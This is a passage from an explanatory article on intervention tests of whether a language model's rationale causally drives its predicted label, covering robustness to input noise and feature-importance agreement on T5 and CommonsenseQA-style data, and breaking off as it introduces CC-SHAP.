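# Intervention Tests of Whether a Model's Rationale Drives Its Prediction

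## What it means for a rationale to drive a prediction

When a language model answers a question, it can also generate natural-language text giving reasons for its answer. This text is the *rationale*, and the answer itself, such as a letter or phrase in response to a multiple-choice question, is the *label*. The rationale can come before or after the label. When it comes before, most of the literature calls it a *chain of thought*. People read rationales to find out why a model answered as it did, which requires some connection between the rationale and how the model produced the answer. Nothing in the way language models work guarantees this connection, so researchers test for it by *intervention*, which means deliberately changing one part of the input or rationale, holding the rest fixed, and seeing what else changes.

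CommonsenseQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, includes the question "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" The options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) trained T5, a 220-million-parameter language model, to answer such questions and explain its answers. It correctly answered "have fun", then gave the rationale "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do". A human annotator wrote a better one: "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." If a model had written the annotator's sentence, what would have to be true for that sentence to have produced the label?

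To drive the prediction, the sentence would have had to exist before the label, and the label would have had to depend on it. If we gave the same model the same question with a different sentence in that place, such as one about greasy food and upset stomachs, "have fun" should become less likely. T5's actual rationale fails the first condition because T5 wrote the label first. The rationale could still accurately describe how the label came about, but that is a different property and needs its own word.

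### Faithful, plausible, relied upon

A rationale is *faithful* if it accurately represents the process by which the model reached its answer, and *plausible* if it convinces a human reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that human judgement of a rationale's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness. Someone who could tell by reading whether a rationale matched the model's process would already understand the model and wouldn't need the rationale. The hamburger sentence, for example, is plausible from everyday experience, but that is not evidence about how a model reached its answer. They also argued that the measurement should not depend on whether the model's answer is correct, since people need explanations of wrong predictions as much as right ones.

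The same paper argues that it is more useful to ask how faithful rationales are for a given model, task or region of inputs than to treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. Because an explanation approximates the model's process, it loses information, and someone can always find an input on which the explanation doesn't match the process.

*Reliance* is the degree to which the answer causally depends on the text of the rationale. Many tests measure it because experimenters can do so by editing that text, but it is only part of faithfulness. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, require a faithful chain of thought to have three properties. Let X be the input, R the rationale and Y the label. The rationale must be sufficient, meaning that R alone leaves little uncertainty about Y (the entropy H(Y | R) is low). It must be complete, meaning that X adds almost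 nothing about Y once R is known (the conditional mutual information I(X; Y | R) is close to zero). It must also be necessary, meaning that perturbing R changes Y. These properties are logically independent. For example, a model can ignore a rationale that contains everything needed to work out the answer, or rely heavily on one that omits something important in the prompt. Reliance corresponds to necessity, so measuring it requires perturbing the rationale rather than only reading transcripts.

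*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws different distinctions: causal relevance (altering a step alters the conclusion), causal dependence (the conclusion actually depends on the stated steps), completeness and soundness. It applies soundness less strictly, since a model can itself reason badly. In one example, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, which is 30 cm, and the prompt contains the false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. The model works through Pythagoras, copies 32 into its last step, concludes "32 cm" and never mentions the hint. The paper classifies this as a failure of causal dependence, because the hint determined the conclusion. But if someone changed the 32 in the last step to 30, the model might well answer 30. That would show that the answer relies on the rationale, even though the rationale omits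 the source of the 32.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call reasoning *post-hoc* when the model produces it after the conclusion is already guaranteed. A chain of thought can therefore be post-hoc even if it appears before the answer. Post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, because a model might settle on an answer immediately and then accurately describe how it did so, though there are more ways for such a description to be wrong.

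### The graph of input, rationale and label

In a causal graph of X, R and Y, an arrow runs from one variable to another if changing the first, with everything else fixed, would change the second. X can affect Y through the rationale (X→R→Y), as when the hamburger question leads to a sentence about good times and that sentence leads to "have fun". X can also affect Y directly (X→Y), if training has tied friends and food to fun closely enough that the model can answer without an intermediate sentence. If only the direct route operates, the question still produces a rationale, but the graph is a fork, X→R and X→Y, with no arrow between R and Y.

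Transcripts from the fork look just like those from the chain. Each has a question, a sensible rationale and a matching label. In the fork, R and Y will agree across thousands of questions because both derive from the same X, just as two thermometers in one room agree without either heating the other. Agreement between rationale and label is therefore no evidence of an arrow between them.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, name four possible causal structures. In a "causal chain", the input affects the rationale, which affects the label. In a "common cause", the input affects the rationale and the label separately, and they describe a model in this condition as explaining a belief it already holds. A "full connection" combines both routes, and in "isolation" neither the input nor the rationale affects the label. A model that writes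 from left to right can have any of these structures, since each token may depend on every token before it but need not depend on any particular one.

Bao and colleagues use different letters, with Z for the instruction, X for the chain of thought and Y for the answer. Their Z is not quite the input, because their experiments keep the question the same and either reword the task description or add a sentence that suggests a wrong answer. So when they find no arrow from Z to Y, the question may still affect the answer directly. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, adds a fourth variable for reasoning models, which write long reasoning, often with checks and corrections, before they answer. The long reasoning and the tidier explanation after it then get separate arrows, and the experimenter has to decide which text counts as R.

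In the notation of causal analysis the intervention is do(R = r′), which means putting a text r′ where the model's own rationale r stood. The arrow R→Y exists if, for some r′,

P(Y | X, do(R = r′)) ≠ P(Y | X, do(R = r)).

This intervention is easier to carry out than most causal experiments. The experimenter pastes r′ into the context and runs the model again, and the model computes its answer from the tokens in the context, with no other record of what it wrote the first time. Interpreting the result is harder, because an unchanged answer does not prove that the arrow from rationale to answer is missing. The question and the rationale may each have been enough alone to produce that answer. Estimating the size of the direct and indirect effects also takes further work.

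### Why generation order decides the test

All this presupposes a gap between R and Y into which edited text can go. A *label-first* model leaves no such gap. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained T5 to output the label, then the word "explanation", then the rationale. By the time the first word of the rationale appears, "have fun" is already out. One can rewrite the rationale into a spirited defence of "indigestion" and the label will stay where it is, for the uninteresting reason that it was there first. The arrow R→Y cannot exist. (An arrow from Y to R can, and probably does, since the model conditions on its own label when it writes the rationale.)

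An experimenter can still ask whether the label and rationale come from shared processing inside the model. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that a large model trained both to label and to imitate human rationales could learn to do each well without drawing on common information. They also quote a concession by this T5 variant's developers that the model might just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation. The experimenter therefore disturbs the input X and observes whether the label Y and the rationale R respond alike. The paper claims only that a strong association between Y and R is necessary for a faithful rationale. The two can share much of their processing even when the rationale describes that processing incorrectly.

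A *rationale-first* model writes its rationale before it predicts, which leaves a gap for intervention. Lanham and colleagues let the model write its reasoning after the words "Let's think step by step", then append a fixed request for the single most likely answer and read off the probability of each option. Before appending that request, an experimenter can cut the rationale short, corrupt it, reword it or replace it with dots. Changing the input X is much less informative here, because it may affect the label through the rationale R or by a path that bypasses it.

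The two orders go by several names. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, uses *predict-then-explain* and *explain-then-predict*. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, call the rationale-first order "reasoning" and the label-first order "rationalization". In their prompts, the question and options are followed by "commonsense says" for reasoning, and by the answer and "because" for rationalization. A *self-rationalizing model* is a single model that generates both the label and the rationale, in either order. Researchers still use both orders. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), for example, has prompts for each, and in the label-first prompt the model is asked to explain the answer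 it has just given.

### Pipelines and the sufficiency assumption

A *pipeline* removes the direct route X→Y from question to label by using two separately trained models. The first reads the question and writes a rationale, and the second predicts the label from the rationale without the question. (On multiple-choice tasks, the second model also receives the answer options.) The question can then affect the label only through the rationale R, so such systems are reputed to be faithful by construction. They rest on the *sufficiency assumption*, that the rationale contains enough for the prediction without the rest of the input. How well that holds depends on who wrote the rationales and under what instructions.

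Most of the human rationales in this literature come from two datasets. One is *e-SNLI*, in which Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) added explanations to a corpus of some 570,000 sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. In one pair, the premise describes a woman standing behind a laughing child in a swing, and the hypothesis describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The label is neutral, and the explanation is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." Annotators saw the label and were asked to write explanations that would make sense to someone who had not read the pair. Camburu and colleagues graded a sample of 1,000 explanations and found an error rate of 9.62%, rising to 19.55% on entailment pairs, where annotators tended to give only part of the reason.

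Common Sense Explanations (CoS-E), by Rajani and colleagues, is the source of the hamburger sentence. It covers two versions of CommonsenseQA. v1.0 has three options per question, with 7,610 training and 950 validation items, and v1.11 has five options, with 9,741 training and 1,221 validation items. Here too the annotators saw the correct answer, but the instructions asked for a brief open-ended explanation of why it was the most appropriate one. The rationales in v1.11 are noisier and about half as long, averaging 7 tokens compared with 13 in v1.0. In both datasets, people explain why the right answer is right, not how a model reached its prediction, so a model that imitates these texts learns to write plausible explanations.

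To measure how much hiding the question reduces accuracy, Wiegreffe and colleagues trained one model to predict the label from the human rationale alone and another to predict it from the rationale and the question. The question made little difference on e-SNLI, where accuracy was 97.67% without it and 98.72% with it. It made more difference on CoS-E, raising accuracy from 84.84% to 90.42% on v1.0 and from 68.63% to 80.84% on v1.11. The v1.0 result looks solid, because Rajani and colleagues had obtained nearly the same accuracies, 84.5% and 89.8%, with a different model. These conditions are favourable because the rationales were written by people who knew the answer. When the first model in the pipeline wrote the rationales instead, accuracy on v1.11 was 45.45%, compared with 55.61% for a single self-rationalizing T5 with half the parameters.

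The rationale in the hamburger item indicates the answer even without the question, since "a good time" points to "have fun" either way. Many rationales don't identify the answer on their own. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person", which correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park", so a model that receives only this rationale has to guess between entailment and contradiction.

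Pipelines still have advantages. On e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues found that generating the explanation first lowered accuracy by about two points but raised the share of correct explanations in a hand-graded sample from 34.68% to 49.8%, or to 64.27% with a better text generator. One can also train a model to write rationales that are sufficient for the answer. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) makes a model answer from a chain of thought of bounded length, without access to the question, and reports average accuracy within about 3–4 points of a variant without the restriction. Its tasks differ from CoS-E, so the comparison is loose, but replacing the question with text written to stand alone ought to reduce accuracy less than replacing it with text that people wrote to accompany the question.

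A pipeline guarantees that the prediction relies on the rationale, but not that the rationale is an accurate record of how the decision was made. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that the first model must implicitly predict a label before it can write a reason for one. If so, the first model makes the decision, by whatever route, and the rationale merely carries it to the second. The training data would not discourage this, since 58% of the human explanations in CoS-E v1.0 contain the correct answer outright. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, found related failure cases for rationales made of highlighted input words. The causal chain in the model can be real and still differ from the one that a reader used to human explanations infers from the highlight. In the earlier paper, they advised treating "inherently interpretable" as a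 claim that needs testing like any other.

Most models in use are not pipelines, so the input can affect the prediction without going through the rationale. The two label-first tests below come from Wiegreffe and colleagues, and the four rationale-first tests come from Lanham and colleagues.

| Test | What the experimenter changes | What the experimenter observes | Generation order |
|---|---|---|---|
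| Robustness equivalence | Random noise added to the input's embeddings | Whether label and rationale break down at the same noise level | Label-first |
| Feature-importance agreement | Removal of the input words that matter most to one output | Whether the other output gets worse | Label-first |
| Truncation | The point at which the rationale stops | Whether the answer stays the same | Rationale-first |
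| Inserted mistakes | One sentence of the rationale, with the remainder written anew | Whether the answer stays the same | Rationale-first |
| Paraphrase | The wording of the rationale, with its meaning kept | Whether accuracy holds up | Rationale-first |
| Filler text | The whole rationale, with dots in its place | Whether any gain in accuracy remains | Rationale-first |

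## Robustness equivalence under input noise

The first of the two label-first tests by Wiegreffe and colleagues adds random noise to the question. If closely connected processing produces the label and the rationale, both should break down at about the same noise level. They called this property *robustness equivalence*.

### Procedure

The experimenter first fine-tunes T5-Base on one dataset's correct labels and human rationales, training it to write the label before the rationale. The model converts each input token into a vector of numbers, its *embedding*. An encoder processes these vectors, and a decoder writes the output one token at a time, using the encoder's result and the tokens it has already written.

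After training, the experimenter adds a random vector to each input embedding, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ², and the model generates its label and rationale as usual. In the printed examples, σ² rises from 0 to 35 in steps of 5. At each level, the experimenter records accuracy, scores the rationales, and counts the flipped labels, which are those that differ from the same model's output without noise. The experimenter then compares the noise levels at which labels and rationales break down.

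There are four possible outcomes:

| | Rationale stable | Rationale unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **Label stable** | Equivalence | Failure |
| **Label unstable** | Failure | Equivalence |

If only one output survives the noise, Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms behind the two cannot be strongly associated.

### The rationale quality score

Flipped labels are easy to count. Rationales are harder, because one can change its wording without getting any worse. The score for them derives from *simulatability*, which is how much better someone predicts a model's answer after reading its rationale than from the input alone. People used to do the predicting. Wiegreffe and colleagues used two more T5 models as helpers, one trained on inputs with human rationales and one on inputs alone:

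rationale quality = acc(IR→O) − acc(I→O)

Here I is the input, R is the rationale, and O is the gold label (the dataset's correct answer). Only the self-rationalizing model receives noisy input, while the helpers read the clean question. To check the automated score, one of the researchers graded 60 items from each of two datasets by hand and agreed with the score on 82.5% of them.

Simulatability in the strict sense requires the helpers to predict the model's own label. Under heavy noise, the model often produces no usable label, so the helpers predict gold labels instead. In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) later found further support for using gold labels. A score reacted less to noise when its helper had trained on the model's own labels and rationales, possibly because that helper had overfitted to the model's degenerate outputs.

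After the switch, a low score can mean either a poor rationale or just a wrong label with a rationale to match, as Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge. Human rationales score 21.26 points on CoS-E v1.0, 19.09 on v1.11 and 7.77 on e-SNLI, while T5's own rationales score −6.21, −6.06 and −0.86 even without noise. On v1.0, T5 is right 64.84% of the time and the question-only helper 69.16%, so a good rationale for a wrong T5 answer can lead the other helper to miss a question it would otherwise get right.

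As noise increases, the score falls to a minimum and then climbs back towards zero. It climbs because a rationale that points to a wrong option misleads the helper, but the helper ignores a row of punctuation marks and answers from the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore treat every noise level beyond the minimum as unstable, regardless of the score. Some rule like this is necessary, since a rationale that the helper ignored completely would score 0, which is higher than T5's −6.21 without noise.

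### Results on T5

On CoS-E v1.0, accuracy fell most between σ² = 15 and σ² = 20, and rationale quality was lowest at 20. On v1.11, rationale quality was also lowest at 20, and most label changes occurred between 10 and 20. On e-SNLI, most label changes occurred between 15 and 30. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that labels and rationales were strongly associated on all three datasets.

The hamburger question from CoS-E v1.0 follows the pattern. Noise at σ² = 5 did not change the output. At 10 the label was still "have fun", but the rationale changed to "eating a hamburger with friends is fun". At 15 the rationale was a longer version of the original sentence. All of these rationales support the label. At 20 a garbled piece of the question, mixed with placeholder tokens from T5's pretraining, replaced the label, and the rationale was "a hamburger is a hamburger". At 25 the output was mostly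 quotation marks, at 30 it was "a indigestion" repeated, and at 35 it was the letter "a" and a string of backticks.

Another item passes in the same way but is less reassuring. The question asks what a computer might cause for someone who is using it to talk to their granddaughter, and the correct answer is "happiness". T5 answered "stress", with the rationale "a computer is used to communicate with a granddaughter". Up to σ² = 15, the label did not change and the rationale changed only to "a computer is used to talk to people". At σ² = 20, both collapsed. The label and rationale were stable at the same noise levels, but the rationale never gave a reason for stress.

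### Why both outputs can fail together

The noise corrupts the input, and the decoder generates both the label and the rationale from the same encoding of that input. Once the encoding is bad enough, neither output can be sensible, even if the model produces them by completely separate routes.

Later work on the internals of language models makes this worry more concrete. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding Gaussian noise with swapping a word for a similar one. In GPT-2 small, noise largely removed the link that one component normally makes from the second mention of a name to the first. They take this as tentative evidence that noise breaks the model's mechanisms by giving it inputs unlike any it has seen. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, found a similar effect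 in a small Gemma-2 model that had to identify the illogical one of two statements. With noise, the model gave both answers about the same probability. When they instead swapped words so that the other answer became correct, the model favored that answer. Noise can therefore destroy the model's ability to do the task when the experimenter only wanted to remove information relevant to the answer.

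The strength of the noise also matters a lot. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), noise only slightly weaker than usual can let a model recover the correct completion. Zhang and Nanda set their noise at three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. The σ² in the T5 test is an absolute number, so a value of 20 means little for a model whose embeddings have a different scale. Anyone repeating the test should report the noise relative to the scale of the model's embeddings.

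Some of the breakdown is also an artefact of scoring. T5's label counts as wrong if the model omits the delimiter "explanation:" between label and rationale, so accuracy at high noise falls to 0 rather than to chance. On a question about what to do when communicating with one's boss, T5 still wrote the correct answer, "transfer of information", several times at σ² = 20 and 25, but it omitted the delimiter.

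Noise can also change the rationale indirectly, by changing the label. One item asks where a man who wants air conditioning while he watches a game is likely to have it installed. T5 answers "house" until σ² = 20, when the label becomes "movie theatre" and the rationale becomes "movie theatre is the only option that is not a movie". Suppose a model picks its label by some opaque process and then writes a rationale from the label alone. Its rationale would change whenever its label did, so it would do very well on robustness equivalence even though its rationales didn't describe how it chose its labels. To rule this out, an experimenter could force the original label into the decoder and check whether noise on the input still spoils the rationale.

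The published numbers suggest that this matters. Adding the quality score to the question-only accuracy gives the accuracy of the helper that read T5's rationales:

| Dataset | T5's own label accuracy | Accuracy of the helper reading T5's rationales |
|---|---|---|
| CoS-E v1.0 | 64.84% | 62.95% |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 55.61% | 55.69% |
| e-SNLI | 90.81% | 90.09% |

The two columns never differ by more than two points. We would expect this if the helper mostly infers T5's label from the rationale, though equal averages can't prove it. In that case, the rationale curve largely repeats the label curve, at least until the text becomes gibberish, so we would expect both to fall at the same noise level. Chen and colleagues found that sentences that merely combine the question with the correct answer get quite high quality scores, and T5's "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do" is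 close to such a sentence.

Wiegreffe and colleagues present the test as a necessary but not sufficient check on faithfulness. Equal robustness may not even be necessary. A label is a short phrase that the model can copy from the options, while a rationale in e-SNLI is about twelve tokens long. The rationale could therefore degrade at lower noise levels than the label, even if the same internal reason produced both.

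### Matching averages, mismatched items

The curves are averages over a dataset, and averages can agree when the items do not. Suppose there are 100 items, and that noise breaks 10 labels at σ² = 10, 30 at 15, 80 at 20 and all of them at 25. Suppose it also breaks exactly as many rationales at each level. The two curves are then identical. The number of items on which only one output has broken depends on which rationales go first:

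| σ² | Labels broken | Rationales broken | Mismatches, same order | Mismatches, unrelated order (expected) | Mismatches, opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 20 |
| 15 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 42 | 60 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 32 | 40 |
| 25 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the opposite order, at σ² = 20, the labels of items 1 to 80 and the rationales of items 21 to 100 have broken. Forty items therefore fail by the test's own standard, because only their label or only their rationale has broken. At σ² = 15, a majority of the items failed, sixty in all.

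If noise has broken each of the two outputs on a share p of items, the share of mismatched items, where only one output has broken, can be anything from 0 to 2·min(p, 1 − p). It is 2p(1 − p) if the two break independently. At very low or very high noise, the two outputs have to agree on nearly all items, so agreement there is not evidence that they are linked. The experimenter should count all four outcomes at the most informative noise levels, where each output has broken on about half the items, and compare the share of mismatches with 2p(1 − p).

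The quality score doesn't help much with that count, because for a single item it can only be −1, 0 or 1, and it is 0 whenever the rationale makes no difference to whether the helper is right. When Chen and colleagues scored 250 good rationales written by GPT-3, 60% got a 0. An item-by-item version needs another way to judge whether a rationale has broken, such as having a person read it.

### Later uses

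The T5 result dates from 2020 and concerns a small fine-tuned model, so we can't infer from it how current models behave. Chen and colleagues later applied the same noise to a larger T5 trained on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with better human rationales than those in CoS-E. They were comparing ways of scoring rationales, including their own measure, REV, which measures how much new information a rationale adds in support of the label the model predicted. When the model generated the label before the rationale, REV did not drop for σ² up to about 20. Under some of this noise, the model predicted wrong labels and then wrote reasonable-sounding rationales for them. The gold-label quality score behaved differently because the wrong predictions came to dominate it. Whether label and rationale seem to degrade together therefore depends partly on how one scores the rationale.

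In one of their examples, the question was what is likely to happen if you do housework all day. The model answered "get tired" up to σ² = 10. At σ² = 15 it answered "backache", but its rationale ended "You are likely to get tired if you're doing housework all day", which supports the earlier answer.

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) were surprised that T5 had passed, and suggested that loose similarity thresholds or design choices that nobody had varied might explain it. The e-SNLI range of 15 to 30 lends some support to their concern about thresholds, since labels and rationales could fail at rather different points within it. Parcalabescu and Frank also objected that tests of this kind measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. The pathways that produce the answer and the explanation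 might not share parameters.

Wiegreffe and colleagues left edits to the input words for future work. The closest follow-up is the word-swapping study by Yeo and colleagues, which used CoS-E and e-SNLI among its datasets and had the models explain after answering. They ran each model on the original input and on a word-swapped version, then copied internal activations from the first run into the second, one layer and position at a time. For each copy, they measured how far it restored the original answer and, separately, the original explanation. Their score is the cosine similarity between the two resulting maps. Across six Gemma-2 models on CoS-E, the score ranged from 13 to 39 out of 100, so the states that mattered for the answer overlapped only partly with those that mattered for the explanation.

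Word edits have no noise parameter like σ², and their effects differ greatly. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) reports that explanations of generative models flip about 20% of the time under word deletion and about 2% under synonym replacement. These rates cover only explanations, so an equivalence test would have to compare them with label flips on the same inputs. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) addresses the lack of a noise parameter by measuring the strength of every edit, whether to the question or to a step of the chain of thought, and comparing only edits of equal strength.

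*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2023) describes robustness equivalence as a necessary condition, but compares vision-language models without adding noise. Its scores are based on how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues had already tried a version of this idea on T5, which they called feature-importance agreement.

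## Feature-importance agreement between label and rationale

If the same processing inside a model produces both the label and the rationale, the input words that matter for one should also matter for the other. Wiegreffe and colleagues call this property *feature-importance agreement*. They tested for it in their label-first T5 models by hiding the words that most influenced one output and checking whether the other output got worse. Unlike noise, which disturbs every word of the question at once, this test targets particular words, so it could in principle detect a model whose label depends on "friends" while its rationale depends on "hamburger".

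### Gradient attribution

The experimenter first needs a number for how much each input token influenced each output, called an *attribution*. Wiegreffe and colleagues used gradients. When the decoder writes a token, it has given that token a score, the *logit*. The gradient of this logit with respect to an input embedding is a vector that describes how fast the logit would change if each coordinate of the embedding moved slightly. They reduced the vector to one number by adding up the absolute values of its coordinates (the L1 norm), then summed over output tokens, keeping label and rationale apart:

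a_L(i) = Σ ‖∇ℓ_k‖₁ over the label tokens k

a_R(i) = Σ ‖∇ℓ_k‖₁ over the rationale tokens k

Here ℓ_k is the logit of output token k, and the gradient is with respect to the embedding of input token i.

Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates, and the input word "friends" had gradients of (0.3, −0.1) for the label token "have" and (0.2, −0.4) for "fun". The L1 norms are 0.4 and 0.6, which sum to a_L = 1.0. Adding the coordinates instead would give 0.2 and −0.2, which cancel, so "friends" would look irrelevant. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the L1 norm did better than the plain sum on CoS-E v1.0, possibly for this reason.

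They also tried multiplying the gradient by the input embedding, which worked about as well as the gradient alone. Yet the two methods shared on average only 17% of the tokens in their top 10%, 24% in their top 20% and 31% in their top 30%. Two random selections would share about 10%, 20% and 30%. Such low agreement is a bad sign for any test that depends on the choice of attribution method.

### Remove and retrain

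An attribution only estimates importance, so it needs its own check. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced one for image classifiers, called *remove and retrain* (ROAR). The experimenter replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest with an uninformative value, in both the training and the test images, and trains a new model from scratch on the altered images. If the ranking is good, accuracy falls further than when the experimenter replaces random pixels.

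Without retraining, a model might fail on images with missing pixels only because it has never seen such images. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, and an existing classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A classifier trained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, but the first classifier couldn't use it. Hooker and colleagues also found that plain gradients and two other common attribution methods did no better than random on images, so it wasn't safe to assume that gradients would work on T5.

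In the T5 version, the experimenter masks the 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens with the highest attribution scores in every question, using the placeholder tokens from T5's pretraining, then retrains the model on the masked training set and tests it on the masked test set. The experimenter also trains and tests a control model with the same share of tokens masked at random. The gradients passed this check, because masking by label attribution lowered label accuracy more than random masking did, and masking by rationale attribution lowered the rationale quality score more than random masking did.

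### The cross-over step

The test of agreement uses the same retrained models but looks at the other output:

| | Label accuracy | Rationale quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Mask tokens important for the label** | Check on the attributions | Test of agreement |
| **Mask tokens important for the rationale** | Test of agreement | Check on the attributions |

Take the hamburger question, cut down to five words, with invented attributions:

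| Word | Label attribution | Rationale attribution |
|---|---|---|
| eating | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| hamburger | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| friends | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| fun | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| indigestion | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If the experimenter masks two words, the label ranking removes "fun" and "friends", and the rationale ranking removes "friends" and "eating". Suppose the experimenter does this for every question in a dataset, retrains, and gets these averages:

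| Words masked | Label accuracy | Rationale quality |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 60% | −8 |
| Top two for the label | 45% | −13 |
| Top two for the rationale | 54% | −15 |

Masking the input words most important to the rationale lowers label accuracy from 60% to 54%, and masking those most important to the label lowers rationale quality from −8 to −13, so the model shows agreement in both directions. But in the hamburger question, the top two words in each ranking have only "friends" in common. A random pair of words includes "friends" 40% of the time, while masking by the rationale ranking removes it every time. If "friends" matters to the label, that difference alone could produce a drop, even though the two outputs rank the other four words quite differently.

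### Results on T5

On CoS-E v1.0, masking the tokens important for the rationale lowered label accuracy more than random masking did, but less than masking the tokens important for the label. Masking the tokens important for the label damaged the rationales more than random masking did on CoS-E v1.0, CoS-E v1.11 and e-SNLI. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that labels and rationales were associated on all three datasets. They published the results only as curves, so the size of the effects is hard to judge.

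A plot of the attributions for the hamburger question shows the label's attribution concentrated on the option "have fun", while the rationale's is spread more evenly over the question, with peaks on words such as "trying". A dataset can therefore pass the test even if the two attributions look rather different on a given item.

The rationale-quality score turns back towards zero once the helper model starts to ignore the rationales, as in the noise test, so Wiegreffe and colleagues used two rules to read the curves. The curves indicate agreement if the one for masking by attribution lies below the one for random masking before either has reached its minimum, or above it after both have passed their minimums. Suppose random masking gives scores of −8, −10 and −12 at the three masking levels, and masking by attribution to the label gives −11, −14 and −9. The scores at 10% indicate agreement.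 At 30%, neither rule applies, because the attribution curve has turned and the random curve apparently has not.

With only three masking levels, it is hard to tell where a curve turns, and a score above or below random can count as a pass depending on where the turn is. The explanation for the turn is also less convincing here than it was for noise. A model retrained on masked questions still learns from intact human rationales, so it should keep writing fluent sentences, which the helper should be less likely to ignore than a row of quotation marks. Anyone repeating the test should use more masking levels and decide how to interpret the curves before looking at them.

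### How little a pass requires

Wiegreffe and colleagues count a model as showing agreement if at least one of the two cross-over results is "notably different from random", but they set no threshold for "notably". Retraining also adds variation, so Hooker and colleagues trained five models for every condition and averaged their results. When Wiegreffe and colleagues tuned their unmasked models, switching among the three best learning rates changed accuracy by up to 1.58 points, so a gap of that size between attribution and random masking would be weak evidence of agreement.

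The test is also much easier to pass when the experimenter masks the words that the label depends on than in the other direction. Masking these words makes the model get more labels wrong, and rationales that defend wrong labels lower the quality score. As with noise, the score would drop even if the model wrote its rationale from the label alone.

Masking by rationale attribution mostly avoids this problem. The gradient of a rationale token's logit holds the already written label fixed, so a_R leaves out any influence a word has on the rationale by changing the label. If masking the words with the highest a_R lowers label accuracy, those words probably matter to both outputs directly. A careful experimenter would require a pass in this direction and treat a pass in the other direction as supporting evidence.

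Even then, copying might explain the result. T5 takes its label from the options in the question, and many of the CoS-E explanations it was trained on repeat the correct answer. It therefore probably relies on the option "have fun" to write both the label and an explanation that includes it. Masking that option would hurt both outputs, no matter how the model had chosen its answer.

Two outputs can also depend on the same word for different reasons. An e-SNLI model might learn to answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "sleeping", whatever the premise. Given a premise about a laughing child, it answers "contradiction" and explains that a child cannot laugh and sleep at the same time. Hiding "sleeping" changes both the label and the explanation, so the model passes the test, even though it never made the comparison with the premise that its explanation describes. The test can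 also fail a model wrongly, because a rationale needs some words only for its phrasing. "Trying" in the hamburger question may have mattered to the rationale simply because T5 repeated the phrase "trying to do".

### The retrained model is a different model

As Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, ROAR evaluates a different model from the one that supplied the attributions. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on attribution for image classifiers, describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds a dataset's key features. This is a serious limitation for feature-importance agreement, which is meant to describe the internals of one particular T5. If label accuracy falls after the experimenter masks the words that the original model used for its rationales, then those words carry information about the label that a new model can't easily recover from the remaining words. Most content words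 in a question of about fourteen tokens carry such information, and two separate models, one writing labels and the other rationales, would probably both need them.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained model can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. On CoS-E, if the label's most important token is usually part of the option the model chose, the mask's position indicates the likely answer. Accuracy would then stay high, and the test would understate how much the token mattered.

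When accuracy doesn't fall, the result is ambiguous, because the masked words may have been unimportant or the remaining words may have carried the same information. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) proposes a recursive version of ROAR to handle this redundancy. After each round of masking and retraining, the experimenter recomputes the attributions and masks the next most important tokens, so a word that the model now relies on in place of a masked one gets masked too. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another problem, a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR scores, though it is unclear how much that matters for short questions.

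### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank avoid retraining by comparing the two sets of attributions directly, one example at a time. Their measure, CC-SHAP, uses *Shapley values*, which divide a model's output probability among the input tokens. It has four steps:

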